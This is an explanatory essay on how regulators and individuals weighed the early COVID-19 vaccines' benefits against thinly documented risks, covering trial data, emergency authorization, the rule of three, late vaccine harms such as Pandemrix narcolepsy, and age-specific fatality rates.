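# Weighing risks and benefits when safety data are thin: the early COVID-19 vaccine debates and what they imply for AI

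## The decision faced in the winter of 2020–21

Two vaccines against SARS-CoV-2, the coronavirus that caused the COVID-19 pandemic, came into public use in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence. One was from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, and the other was from Moderna. Large trials had shown that both prevented most illness, but researchers had followed about half of the participants for roughly two months or less after their second dose. The safety data were therefore thin, meaning that they covered too few people, too short a time, or too few kinds of people to rule out important harms.

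Regulators, governments and private citizens had to decide whether to act on those data or wait for more. Waiting was also dangerous, because people were dying of the infection. The same kind of choice arises whenever a new product could bring a large benefit soon, before anyone can know its rare or late harms. The vaccine rollout is a good test case because the data people had at the time and much of what happened afterward are on record.

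### How the trials worked

Developers test a vaccine on people in three phases. In phase 1, they give it to a few dozen volunteers, mainly to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they give it to hundreds of people and measure the immune response and common side effects. In phase 3, they randomly assign thousands or tens of thousands of people to receive either the vaccine or a placebo (a dummy injection). Christiansen, Thirstrup and Hallgreen (2022), in *Status of Planned and Ongoing Paediatric Trials Investigating COVID-19 Vaccines*, classify the early phases as exploratory and phase 3 as confirmatory. An exploratory trial can show that a vaccine is worth testing in a larger trial, but it is usually too small to show that vaccinated people fall ill less often.

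The headline result of a phase 3 trial is vaccine efficacy, the proportional fall in disease among vaccinated people compared with unvaccinated people in the trial:

efficacy = 1 − (rate of disease in the vaccine group ÷ rate of disease in the placebo group)

In the Pfizer trial, 8 vaccinated people caught COVID-19 over 2,214 person-years of observation (one person-year is one person watched for one year), and 162 people in the placebo group caught it over 2,222 person-years. Those are rates of 3.6 and 72.9 cases per 1,000 person-years, so the vaccine group's rate was 95 percent lower (1 − 3.6/72.9 = 0.95). People often misread this 95 percent efficacy as meaning that 5 percent of vaccinated people fall ill. During the count, about 0.04 percent of the vaccine group fell ill, compared with less than 1 percent of the placebo group. How much a person gains from the vaccine depends on how likely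 they were to catch the disease without it.

At the end of December, *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine* (Baden, El Sahly and colleagues, 2020) reported almost the same results from the Moderna trial.

| | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| People randomized | 43,548, aged 16 and over | 30,420, aged 18 and over |
| Schedule | two doses, 21 days apart | two doses, 28 days apart |
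| COVID-19 cases, vaccine v. placebo | 8 v. 162 | 11 v. 185 |
| Vaccine efficacy (95% interval) | 95.0% (90.3–97.6) | 94.1% (89.3–96.8) |
| Severe cases, vaccine v. placebo | 1 v. 9 | 0 v. 30 |
| Serious adverse events, vaccine v. placebo | 0.6% v. 0.5% | 0.6% v. 0.6% |
| Median follow-up after second dose | about 2 months | 64 days |

A serious adverse event is a grave medical event after a product is used, whether or not the product caused it. In the Moderna trial, two vaccinated participants died, one of cardiopulmonary arrest and one by suicide, and three who received the placebo also died. In any group of 15,000 adults, some will die or go to the hospital within a few months. Investigators therefore compare randomly assigned groups, which should suffer such events equally often unless the vaccine makes a difference. In both trials, the totals for the two groups nearly matched.

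The follow-up was short because the surge in infections that made a vaccine urgent also sped up the trial. Baden and colleagues had expected to need six months after vaccination to collect the 151 cases their design called for, but as infections rose across the United States, they had 196 after a median of two months. Benefit can be shown sooner in such a trial when infections are common, but evidence about late harm still takes time to build up.

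By the usual standards of the field, the trials were strong in what they measured but weak in how long they had followed people. *An Overview Of Vaccine Development, Approval, And Regulation, With Implications For COVID-19* (2020) covers the 35 new vaccines that US regulators approved between 2006 and October 2020. About two-thirds of their pivotal trials measured only an immune response, and a third counted actual disease, as the COVID-19 trials did. But the pivotal trials of that period followed people for a median of 18 months, according to figures that Christiansen and colleagues cite. When Pfizer's vaccine was first authorized, data beyond two months after vaccination were unavailable, according to *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021). Both companies planned to follow participants for two years. Neither trial's results could guide decisions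 about children or pregnant women, and Pfizer had also excluded people with weakened immune systems.

After a product is released, regulators learn about harms by monitoring the people who take it. The United States has a public system for reporting adverse events, a network that searches the medical records of large health care organizations, and a project in which specialists examine difficult cases. The first evidence is usually a safety signal, a pattern of reports suggesting a harm that nobody has yet confirmed. Investigators then compare the reports with the background rate, which is how often the event occurs in similar people who did not take the product. Several European governments suspended a vaccine over such a signal in March 2021.

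### Permission to use an unapproved vaccine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordinarily approves a vaccine once its maker has shown that it is safe and effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended use. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, Krause and Gruber (2020), two senior FDA vaccine officials, wrote that the agency generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up in a sufficient number of people. Many trials run far longer. Participants in the two trials of Shingrix, a shingles vaccine, had median follow-ups of 3.1 and 3.9 years.

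Emergency use authorization allows the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to permit the use of an unapproved medical product in a declared emergency, on less evidence than full approval needs. Congress created it in 2004 to prepare for bioterrorism, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters. The Petrie-Flom Center's *From 9/11 to COVID-19* (2021) presents it against the background of two earlier episodes in the agency's history. Thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug of the 1950s, caused severe birth defects that became the standard argument for strict review. During the AIDS crisis, patients with few options pressed for drugs that had not finished testing. Before 2020 the FDA had used its emergency power for only one vaccine, against anthrax, which was already approved for other purposes.

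The law sets four conditions. The threat must be able to cause a serious or life-threatening disease. The evidence as a whole must make it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective. There must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. And the product's known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks. Since potential risks count, the agency cannot treat the risk of a harm as zero merely because no trial participant suffered it. But the statute gives no rule for how heavily to weigh a harm that is only possible, so the agency must use its own judgment for the hardest part of the comparison.

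"May be effective" is a low bar, and the FDA raised it for products that millions of healthy people would take. In October 2020 it published the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), a guidance document for manufacturers. This was advice, and manufacturers could propose another approach, but the agency made clear what it expected to see:

- at least one well-designed phase 3 trial with an estimated efficacy of 50 percent or more, and a confidence interval whose lower end lay above 30 percent;
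- a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, a period that officials based on when past vaccine injuries had appeared;
- well over 3,000 vaccinated people followed for serious adverse events for at least a month after the last dose;
- enough severe COVID-19 cases in the trial (five or more in the placebo group would generally do) to check that vaccination did not make later infection worse;
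- a plan for tracking deaths, hospitalizations and other serious events among people who received the vaccine under the authorization.

An emergency authorization is also easier to undo than an approval. It ends when the emergency does, and the FDA can revise or revoke it earlier. In 2020 the agency revoked its authorization of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. Everyone offered an authorized vaccine receives a fact sheet saying that the vaccine is investigational, what its benefits and risks are, and that they can refuse it.

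The European Union instead used conditional marketing authorization, which Emer Cooke, head of the European Medicines Agency, described at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Emergency Use Authorization* (2021). This is a real approval for which the company may apply with less complete data than usual, but the balance of benefit and risk must already be positive, and the company must supply further data afterward. Switzerland never had the option of emergency authorization for vaccines. An official of its regulator told the same workshop that the country, which has a history of reluctance toward vaccines, had sped up review and approval within its existing legal procedures. These regulators were reading largely the same trial results, so the labels "emergency" and "conditional" reflect differences in law more than differences in what the regulators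 knew.

### From early use to authorization

Some governments did not wait for phase 3 results. China allowed its military to use one experimental vaccine in June 2020, and from July it offered others to workers with high exposure to the virus. Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine on August 11, after early trials in 76 people and before the phase 3 trial had begun. People who received these vaccines that summer were taking a chance on whether they worked as well as on whether they were safe.

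By December 2020, the short-term benefit of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines was no longer in serious doubt. The open questions were how long protection would last and what harms were too rare or too slow to show up in the trials. Britain authorized the Pfizer vaccine on December 2 and began vaccinating six days later. The FDA authorized it on December 11 and Moderna's on December 18. The European Union authorized Pfizer's on December 21, Moderna's on January 6, AstraZeneca's on January 29, and Janssen's on March 11.

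### Three deciders

A regulator that authorizes a vaccine decides only whether anyone may offer it. Krause and Gruber described the aim as giving people who want an investigational vaccine the chance to benefit, along with confidence that it is unlikely to cause net harm. That judgment is about the whole population of willing recipients and does not imply that every one of them should accept.

Governments had to decide who should get the vaccine first and whether to require it of anyone. Doses were scarce, and many governments gave the very old early access because the infection was most dangerous to them. But there was little direct evidence for that group. Among people aged 75 and over in the Pfizer trial, there were five cases in the placebo group and none in the vaccinated group, which gives an efficacy of 100 percent with a confidence interval from −13 to 100. Governments therefore relied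 mostly on results from younger people. Applying those results to the very old was a sensible inference, supported by strong results in people over 55.

Requiring vaccination needed more evidence than offering it. The usual argument for a mandate is that vaccination protects other people, and the trials provided the least evidence on this point because they counted people with symptoms. The Pfizer data did not cover infection without symptoms, and Baden and colleagues had only preliminary signs that their vaccine prevented some of it. So in December 2020, large randomized trials supported offering the vaccine, but the case for mandating it depended partly on a guess about transmission.

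Individuals had to decide whether to get vaccinated immediately or later. The answer depended on age, health, exposure and how much protection other measures gave. Unlike a regulator, individuals could also wait and see how other people fared. Decisions could differ without anyone being wrong. A regulator could rightly permit a vaccine that a government declined to require, and a healthy 25-year-old working alone at home could put off an injection that a 70-year-old bus driver ought to take the same day.

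### Deep uncertainty

Decision theorists write a choice as a table. Each row is an action, such as taking the vaccine now or waiting. Each column is a way the world might turn out to be, and each cell holds the consequence of that action in that world. If the decider can put a probability on every column and a value on every cell, the standard advice is to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

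EU(a) = p₁·u(a, s₁) + p₂·u(a, s₂) + … + pₘ·u(a, sₘ)

Here pⱼ is the probability of the state sⱼ, and u(a, sⱼ) measures how good the result of action a would be in that state. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) illustrates such a table with roulette, an example of risk with known odds. Nobody knows where the ball will land, but all the gamblers can agree on the chance of each slot.

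Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the full list of possible outcomes. The formula then fails because there is no shared p or because the table lacks a column. A single person can always calculate with a private probability, but that number would not bind anyone else. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organization RAND, also includes disagreement about how the system works and how to value the outcomes in its definition. Disagreement about values is best kept separate, because two people might agree on every probability and still differ over whether a death from an injection is worse than a death from the virus.

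People weighing the vaccines' risks in the winter of 2020–21 were not in complete ignorance, because they had enough evidence to rule out some guesses. Some risks had known probabilities. For example, 84 percent of the people who received Moderna's first dose had a reaction at the injection site, usually pain. Other risks had been identified but had no agreed probability. Animal studies of earlier coronavirus vaccines had raised the worry that vaccination might make a later infection worse, and while the trials showed no sign of this in the short term, Baden and colleagues called the long-term answer unknown. There may also have been harms that nobody had thought to list. But a person who believed that the vaccine killed one recipient in a hundred within weeks was mistaken, because the trials had already shown otherwise. People could reasonably disagree only about harms that were much rarer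 than that, or much slower to appear.

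## What short trials can and cannot rule out

A trial can miss harms that are too rare to show up in its sample, that appear after follow-up ends, or that affect only people it excluded. The FDA's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine Emergency Use Authorization Review Memorandum*, which made the case for authorizing the vaccine in December 2020, lists all three gaps among the unknown risks. Each gap needs a different remedy. Tripling the number of participants makes rarer harms detectable, but it can't reveal harms that appear after two months if follow-up ends then, or show what a vaccine does in pregnancy if no participants are pregnant.

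### Harms too rare for the sample

Suppose that a vaccine causes some harm in a share p of the people who receive it. Each recipient then escapes with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, all n recipients in a trial escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When a trial has no cases, statisticians usually reject any value of p that would have made so clean a result less than 5 percent likely. The largest value that survives is the solution of

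(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) almost equals −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If none of n people has a particular adverse event, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. This rule of three works for groups of more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero.

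In *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*, a presentation to the FDA's outside advisers, Fink (2020) said that the agency ordinarily expects safety data on at least 3,000 recipients in the relevant age groups. If none of the 3,000 suffers a particular harm, its rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If none of the 21,720 people who received the vaccine in the Pfizer trial suffered it, the bound falls to about 1 in 7,200. If the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines share the same harms, and none of Moderna's roughly 15,000 recipients suffered it either, combining the two groups lowers the bound to about 1 in 12,300.

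| True rate of the harm | Cases expected among 21,720 recipients | Chance that the trial has no case | Cases if 100 million people take the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22 | almost zero | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.2 | 11% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.43 | 65% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.22 | 80% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 98% | 100 |

A harm that affects 1 recipient in 50,000 would have about a 65 percent chance of not appearing in a trial of this size, but it would injure 2,000 people in a campaign that reached 100 million.

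The rule also assumes that a single case would reveal the harm, which is often false because most illnesses also occur in unvaccinated people. Four vaccinated participants in the Pfizer trial developed Bell's palsy, a usually temporary paralysis of the face, and nobody in the placebo group did. If the vaccine made no difference, all four cases would still occur in the vaccine group 1 time in 16. Eight vaccinated people and four on placebo had appendicitis, and chance alone would produce a split at least that unfavorable to the vaccine about 19 percent of the time. The FDA reviewers judged that neither illness was more frequent than in the general population, but they asked for surveillance of Bell's palsy. A trial that compares dozens of conditions will almost certainly show a few uneven splits by chance, so a small number of real injuries can be impossible to distinguish from coincidence.

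Anaphylaxis, a severe and rapid allergic reaction, is much easier to attribute to an injection. No vaccinated participant in the trial had it. But while the FDA was still reviewing the application, it learned of two cases among roughly the first 15,000 people vaccinated in Britain, both in people who had had anaphylaxis before. Two cases give only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 in 62,000 to 1 in 2,100, so the true rate could have been low enough for the trial to miss. The trial had also excluded people with a history of serious reactions to any vaccine or to this vaccine's ingredients, although it had admitted people with other allergies.

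An upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. A bound of 1 in 7,200 is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, and the true rate may be zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the result becomes even more pessimistic when an analyst combines several such bounds. Suppose someone lists ten injuries that nobody in the trial suffered and assigns each a rate of 1 in 7,200. Those rates add up to 1 in 720. But because nobody suffered any of the ten, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 1 in 7,200 for the whole list.

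### Harms too late for the follow-up

The rule of three applies only to people whom investigators were still following when a harm would have appeared. When Pfizer applied for authorization, its trial had followed no one for much more than 14 weeks after the second dose. For any harm that begins later than that, n was zero, so the trial set no upper bound on its rate. For a harm that occurs at a constant rate over time, zero cases in the vaccine group's 2,214 person-years would give an upper bound of about 1 case per 740 people per year.

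According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, Peter Marks, who headed the FDA center responsible for vaccines, estimated in September 2020 that vaccines typically had between 8,000 and 160,000 person-years of follow-up when the agency licensed them. He said an emergency authorization would probably have a quarter or perhaps half as much. Marks expected large databases of medical records to make up the difference once people were taking the vaccine. That answers the worry that regulators would be slow to notice a late harm, but they would notice it only in people who had already been vaccinated.

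The FDA's reason for accepting two months was an argument from experience. As Mezher (2020) reported in *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*, Marks named the harms the agency had in mind: Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves; transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord; and vasculitis, an inflammation of blood vessels. Marks said that these tend to show up within six weeks to two months, and conceded of the chosen period, "It's not perfect." Krause and Gruber gave the fuller version, which runs as follows:

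1. Harms that vaccines plausibly cause generally begin within six weeks.
2. The COVID-19 vaccines resemble earlier vaccines in whatever makes this so.
3. A median follow-up of two months therefore lets investigators see most such harms begin, with some time left to evaluate them.

Krause and Gruber supported the six-week claim by citing the Vaccine Injury Table, as did Fink. A US compensation program uses this table to decide when to presume that a vaccine caused an injury. The table, reproduced in the online federal code of regulations (eCFR), allows 4 hours for anaphylaxis after a flu vaccine, 3 to 42 days for Guillain-Barré syndrome, and 1 to 21 days for a bowel obstruction after rotavirus vaccine. It sets no time limit for one injury, reactivation of the live virus in chickenpox vaccine.

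The table is better evidence about familiar harms than about unfamiliar ones. It lists an injury only after researchers have linked that injury to a vaccine, which is easiest when the injury soon follows vaccination. A disorder that began five years after vaccination might never be listed, because its cases would be hard to pick out among many coincidental ones.

Guillain-Barré syndrome fits the claim well. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* examined 21 years of US reports and found 1,534 with usable dates. In about 90 percent of these, the illness began within 60 days of vaccination. But people are more likely to report an illness that closely follows an injection, so the reports would cluster early to some extent even if vaccines did not cause the syndrome.

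*Assessing the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome in older adults* avoids much of that problem. It compared the same patients in England before and after day 42 following vaccination against RSV, a common respiratory virus. The risk was 3.3 times as high in the earlier period, with the increase mostly on days 8 to 21, and the vaccine accounted for about 23 cases per million doses. The result seems to confirm that harms appear early, but the design partly assumes this by treating the weeks after day 42 as normal. It would not detect a harm that continued at a steady rate.

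### When earlier harms began and when people recognized them

In 1976 the US government vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks against a swine flu that it feared would become a pandemic. Unusually large field trials had found the vaccine safe. According to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), an insiders' account, surveillance then found what looked like too many cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome among recipients, and officials stopped the program on December 16.

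The difficulty was deciding how many cases were too many. About 2 people in 100,000 develop Guillain–Barré syndrome each year, according to *Is an Increased Risk of Developing Guillain–Barré Syndrome Associated with Seasonal Influenza*. At that rate, about 100 of the 45 million people vaccinated would have fallen ill by coincidence within six weeks of their injection. Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar still considered the cause unclear, but in the Federal Register (2017) the US government cited studies showing that the 1976 vaccine and a 2009 flu vaccine had each caused some cases.

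The 1976 harm began early. *Risk of Guillain-Barré Syndrome Among Older Adults Receiving Influenza Vaccine in Taiwan* cites reports that the risk rises within six weeks of flu vaccination and peaks in the first two or three. This timing supports the six-week claim. Officials recognized the harm within about ten weeks of the first injections. The field trials had missed it because it was rare, so a longer trial of the same size would probably have missed it too.

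Narcolepsy after Pandemrix is the hardest case for the FDA's argument. Narcolepsy is a chronic disorder that causes overwhelming sleepiness and often sudden loss of muscle control. Pandemrix, which Finland began using in October 2009, was a vaccine against that year's flu pandemic. It contained an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. *Increased Incidence and Clinical Picture of Childhood Narcolepsy* (Partinen, Saarenpää-Heikkilä and colleagues, 2012) reports that doctors diagnosed narcolepsy in 54 Finnish children under 17 in 2010, about 17 times the usual rate. Fifty of them had received Pandemrix. Their symptoms began between 0 and 242 days after the injection, with a median of about six weeks, so roughly half fell ill after the window the FDA later relied on.

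Recognizing the possible link took much longer. A seven-year-old boy saw doctors in December 2009 and was diagnosed in February 2010, when Finnish neurologists began to discuss whether the vaccine might be involved. The suspicion became public only in August, long after most European vaccination campaigns had ended. More than 30 million Europeans had received the vaccine, according to figures in *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England*. Nobody had thought to look for narcolepsy because no one had reported it after a vaccine before. Diagnosis also took about eight months on average from the first symptoms.

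Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues (2012), in *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence*, estimated that the vaccine caused narcolepsy in 1 of every 16,000 vaccinated Finns aged 4 to 19. To keep publicity from inflating the count, they ended their main analysis the day before the news broke. Estimates elsewhere were often lower. In England, the estimate was 1.9 cases per 100,000 doses in people under 19, or about 1 in 53,000 doses.

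At the Finnish rate, a trial with 21,720 vaccinated children would have had 1.4 cases of narcolepsy on average, and a 26 percent chance of none. If it had stopped after two months, it would probably have recorded at most unusual tiredness in one child. Yet even this harm began within months, and the long delays were mainly in diagnosis. *Characterization of the Increase in Narcolepsy following the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic* found that recorded narcolepsy in Sweden was still rising slowly in 2017, and attributed part of the rise to patients whose doctors had mistaken their sleepiness for ordinary teenage behavior.

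The dengue vaccine Dengvaxia caused harm in a different way. Dengue is often worse the second time a person catches it, and in children who had never had it, the vaccine seems to have acted like a first infection. A vaccinated child could stay well for years before catching dengue. In the large trials, an excess of hospital admissions among the youngest children appeared only in the third year. The Philippines began vaccinating schoolchildren in 2016, and more than 800,000 had received Dengvaxia by November 2017, when its maker, Sanofi, warned that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in people without an earlier infection. A six-week window cannot rule out this kind of harm, because the vaccinated person becomes ill only after a later infection.

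Animal studies of earlier coronavirus vaccines had raised the worry that a COVID-19 vaccine could make the disease worse, and Fink also cited a 1960s RSV vaccine that had done this in people. The surge of infections made the COVID-19 trials more informative about this risk, because many participants were exposed to the virus within weeks. Nearly all the severe cases were in the placebo groups, and vaccinated macaques showed no sign of worse disease either. But two months of follow-up would be too short to reveal a danger that arose only as immunity waned.

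### Whether experience with older vaccines carried over

The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), instructions that the recipient's cells use to make a viral protein. Regulators had not licensed any mRNA drug or vaccine before the pandemic, according to *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials*. In December 2020, some of the FDA's advisers cited this novelty as a reason to want long-term data.

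Krause and Gruber conceded that there could be reasons to wait longer, but they defended two months of follow-up on three grounds: long experience with vaccine injuries, the urgency of the pandemic, and the large benefit that a vaccine would have to show. Only the experience bears on whether late harm was likely. The urgency and the benefit are reasons to accept a risk of late harm, and they would be just as strong if the claim that vaccine injuries generally start within six weeks were false.

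The argument for applying experience with earlier vaccines to mRNA vaccines is biological. The injected mRNA breaks down within days, leaving an immune response to a viral protein, as most other vaccines do. If late injuries come from that response, they should appear on roughly the same timetable as with other vaccines. *COVID-19 Vaccination in Patients With Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (Tse, Moayyedi and colleagues, 2021) adds that researchers had studied the technology for more than a decade and that it involves no live virus.

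Pandemrix shows the limits of such reasoning. It was a flu vaccine, one of the best-known kinds of vaccine, and it still produced an injury that nobody had listed as a risk. In 2012, researchers were unsure what part the adjuvant had played. According to Fink, the FDA's ordinary licensing standard usually called for six months of follow-up, but this could be longer if the adjuvant was new. If a new adjuvant is a reason for longer follow-up, it would be odd not to treat a whole new technology as one too.

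The two-month argument supports the conclusion that most injuries of the kinds already known from other vaccines would have begun before the data reached the FDA, provided they were common enough to appear in the trial at all. It gives less assurance about new kinds of injury, and hardly any about injuries triggered by a later infection.

### People left out of the trials

Pfizer's investigators gave pregnancy tests before each injection and withheld the vaccine from anyone who tested positive. By mid-November 2020, 23 participants had still reported pregnancies, 12 of them in the vaccine group. The only reported complications, a miscarriage and a case of retained tissue, were in the placebo group, and the outcomes of the other pregnancies were not yet known. Even if all 12 pregnancies in the vaccine group had ended without harm, the exact version of the rule of three would have allowed a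 rate of harm as high as 22 percent. At least four of the 12 women had been injected before their last menstrual period, and therefore before conceiving. A study of fertility and development in rats was unfinished.

Excluding pregnant women from a trial protects their fetuses from an unknown risk while the trial runs, but the risk stays unknown. Once the vaccine is in use, a pregnant nurse has to decide whether to take it, with almost no evidence from other pregnant women. Christiansen and colleagues point out that whenever developers leave a group out, the burden of the uncertainty passes to its members.

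The authorization covered 16- and 17-year-olds, but few of them were in the trial. The main safety group included 53 vaccinated participants of that age, enough to rule out only harms more common than about 1 in 18. The FDA reviewers thought it biologically reasonable to extend the results from young adults to them, while some advisers objected that there were too few data. The advisory committee voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks for everyone aged 16 and over.

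Later trials in children and adolescents were also small. The one that supported extending the European approval to ages 12 to 15 enrolled 2,260 adolescents, including those on placebo. In the trial for ages 5 to 11, 1,518 children received the vaccine and the median follow-up was 2.3 months, according to *Effectiveness of the BNT162b2 vaccine in preventing morbidity and mortality*. With that many children, a harm that never appeared in the trial could still have a true rate of up to about 1 in 500. If a harm affected 1 child in 5,000, there was about a 74 percent chance that none of the vaccinated children would have it. Data from adults could fill the gap only for harms that do not depend on age, which left out heart inflammation, later found to be most frequent in adolescents and young adults.

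### Choosing a comparison class

Every new product lacks long-term data, so that fact alone cannot distinguish a reckless choice from a sensible one. A person can start with an estimate based on how similar products (the comparison class) have turned out, then revise it using the new product's own trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends this approach when nobody has yet observed the event in question. It argues that deliberately pessimistic assumptions can distort later decisions, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative" about what the evidence suggests.

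The arithmetic is simple:

expected risk = (chance that the product has such a harm) × (rate of the harm if it does)

Suppose someone judges that 1 new vaccine in 20 has a late harm as common as narcolepsy was among young Finns given Pandemrix (1 in 16,000). The expected risk per recipient is then 1/20 × 1/16,000, or 1 in 320,000. The figure of 1 in 20 is only an illustration, and the expected risk rises in proportion to it. Someone certain of such a harm would put the risk at 1 in 16,000, and anyone who expects a higher risk would need to explain why this vaccine should be more dangerous than Pandemrix.

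The answer depends on how the class is defined. One option is the 35 vaccines that US regulators had newly approved since 2006. Even if none of them had caused a late harm, the rule of three, applied to vaccines instead of people, would still allow for up to about 8 percent of such vaccines causing one.

A skeptic could reply that the proper class is vaccines that governments rushed out against a feared pandemic. The flu vaccines of 1976 and 2009 belong to it, and both caused some cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. By that standard an injury looks likely, though still rare. *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later* collects estimates of 1.4 to 8 extra cases of narcolepsy per 100,000 vaccinated young people. Choosing the narrow class over the broad one therefore changes whether we should expect an unlisted harm, but has much less effect on how often we should expect it to occur.

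The method fails when the class has no members, as with licensed mRNA vaccines in 2020. It also fails when the older products differ from the new one in the feature that might cause harm, or when nobody monitored their recipients closely enough to detect it. People who have read the same trial report may then choose different classes for defensible reasons and reach different probabilities, which is one way deep uncertainty arises.

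Health authorities disagreed about offering the vaccine to patients with weakened immune systems. Canada's national advisory committee advised providers not to offer it to groups excluded from the trials until more evidence came in, except to individuals whose likely benefit outweighed the risk. US health officials let such patients choose vaccination after counseling about the missing data. Tse and colleagues, writing for Canada's gastroenterologists, agreed with the US approach. They relied on the record of earlier non-live vaccines in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, which had caused no serious adverse events even in those taking immunosuppressants. They rated the evidence for patients on these drugs as low-certainty and made only a conditional recommendation, but they had decades of records on the same kind of patient. On pregnancy, the FDA could tell its advisers only that it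 had too little data to describe the risk and none that would justify advising against the vaccine.

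## Comparing the vaccine's risk with the risk of going without it

A pregnant nurse deciding about the vaccine in December 2020 had almost no data on its effects in pregnancy, and not much more on what COVID-19 would do to her or her fetus. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the chair of COVID-19 work on Britain's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) recalled both gaps. The committee, which advises the government on who should get which vaccine, considered the early evidence of extra danger from infection during pregnancy inconclusive. It named pregnancy as a risk factor for severe COVID-19 only in December 2021.

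Someone who declines a vaccine still faces the risk of infection, so the vaccine's unknown risk has to be compared with that risk, part of which is also unknown. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking organization, describes the usual comparison as the risk from the vaccine against the risk from contracting the disease. The risk from the disease depends on both the chance of catching it and the harm it does. Lewis and Bonsall (2022), in *Risk-benefit analysis of emergency vaccine use*, give the example of Ebola, which is so lethal that health workers in Guinea used a vaccine against it in 2016 while phase 3 trials were still running.

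### Whether the two unknowns cancel

Nobody had caught SARS-CoV-2 before late 2019, so in December 2020 no doctor could say how either the infection or the vaccine would affect people after five years. These unknown risks were not necessarily equal, so they could not simply be left out of the comparison.

As the coronavirus multiplies in the body, it makes cells produce the same viral protein that the mRNA vaccines do, along with the virus's other proteins. If the immune response to that protein caused some late injury, infection should cause it too, perhaps more often. This argument does not cover injuries from the vaccines' other ingredients, such as the fatty particles that carry the mRNA.

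The main reason against canceling is that a vaccinated person is certain to be exposed to the vaccine, but an unvaccinated person may never catch the virus. Vaccinated people can also still be infected, and then they bear both risks. Let v be the expected late harm from the vaccine, h the expected late harm from an infection, q the chance of infection without the vaccine, and e the share of the infection's late harm that the vaccine prevents. Then:

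late harm if vaccinated = v + q(1 − e)h

late harm if never vaccinated = qh

Vaccination lowers the total only if v is less than q·e·h. Suppose e is 0.95, although nobody knew its value at the time. For a person with a 10 percent chance of infection, vaccination lowers the total only if an infection does more than ten times as much late harm as the vaccine. For a person with an 80 percent chance over several years, the threshold is only about 1.3 times. So even if the late effects of the vaccine and the virus were equally uncertain, someone who lives in isolation should weigh them differently from a bus driver.

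Doctors also knew more about the effects of infection than about those of the vaccine. By the time of the vaccine debates, they had seen tens of millions of infections, many deaths, and survivors who still had symptoms months later (long COVID). Some viruses are also known to cause illness long after the first infection, as chickenpox does when it returns as shingles. Vaccines have a better record, though Pandemrix and Dengvaxia are exceptions. For adults, the unknown effects of infection were therefore probably more worrying than those of the vaccine.

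The case for vaccinating children was weaker. In July 2021 the JCVI stated that, according to emerging large studies, children's risk of long COVID was very low and similar to their risk of aftereffects from other respiratory infections. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty quickly because so many children had caught the virus, and their findings lowered the expected benefit of vaccinating healthy children.

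The unknowns do cancel in one comparison, between taking the vaccine now and taking it four months later. A person who will be vaccinated either way bears the same late risk. Waiting lowers that risk only if new evidence changes the decision, and four months of waiting can't reveal a harm that takes five years to appear. Worry about very late effects is therefore a reason to refuse the vaccine or to wait many years, but hardly a reason to wait four months.

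### The risk of death by age

The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die of the infection. Deaths are fairly easy to count, but many infected people never take a test, so researchers estimate infections by looking for antibodies in blood samples. When few people have been infected, small errors in the antibody test can greatly distort the estimate. If 2 percent of a population has had the virus and the test wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, about a third of the positive results are false and the estimated fatality rate is about a third too low.

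Brazeau, Verity and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Infection Fatality Ratio*, screened 175 antibody studies, kept 10, and corrected those for errors. They found that an infected person's risk of death doubled with about every eight years of age. Their central estimates were 0.03 percent for people aged 20 to 24, 0.60 percent for ages 55 to 59, and 5.66 percent for ages 80 to 84, nearly 200 times the rate for the youngest of the three. The ranges are wide; in a new population, the rate for people in their late fifties could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 3.64 percent.

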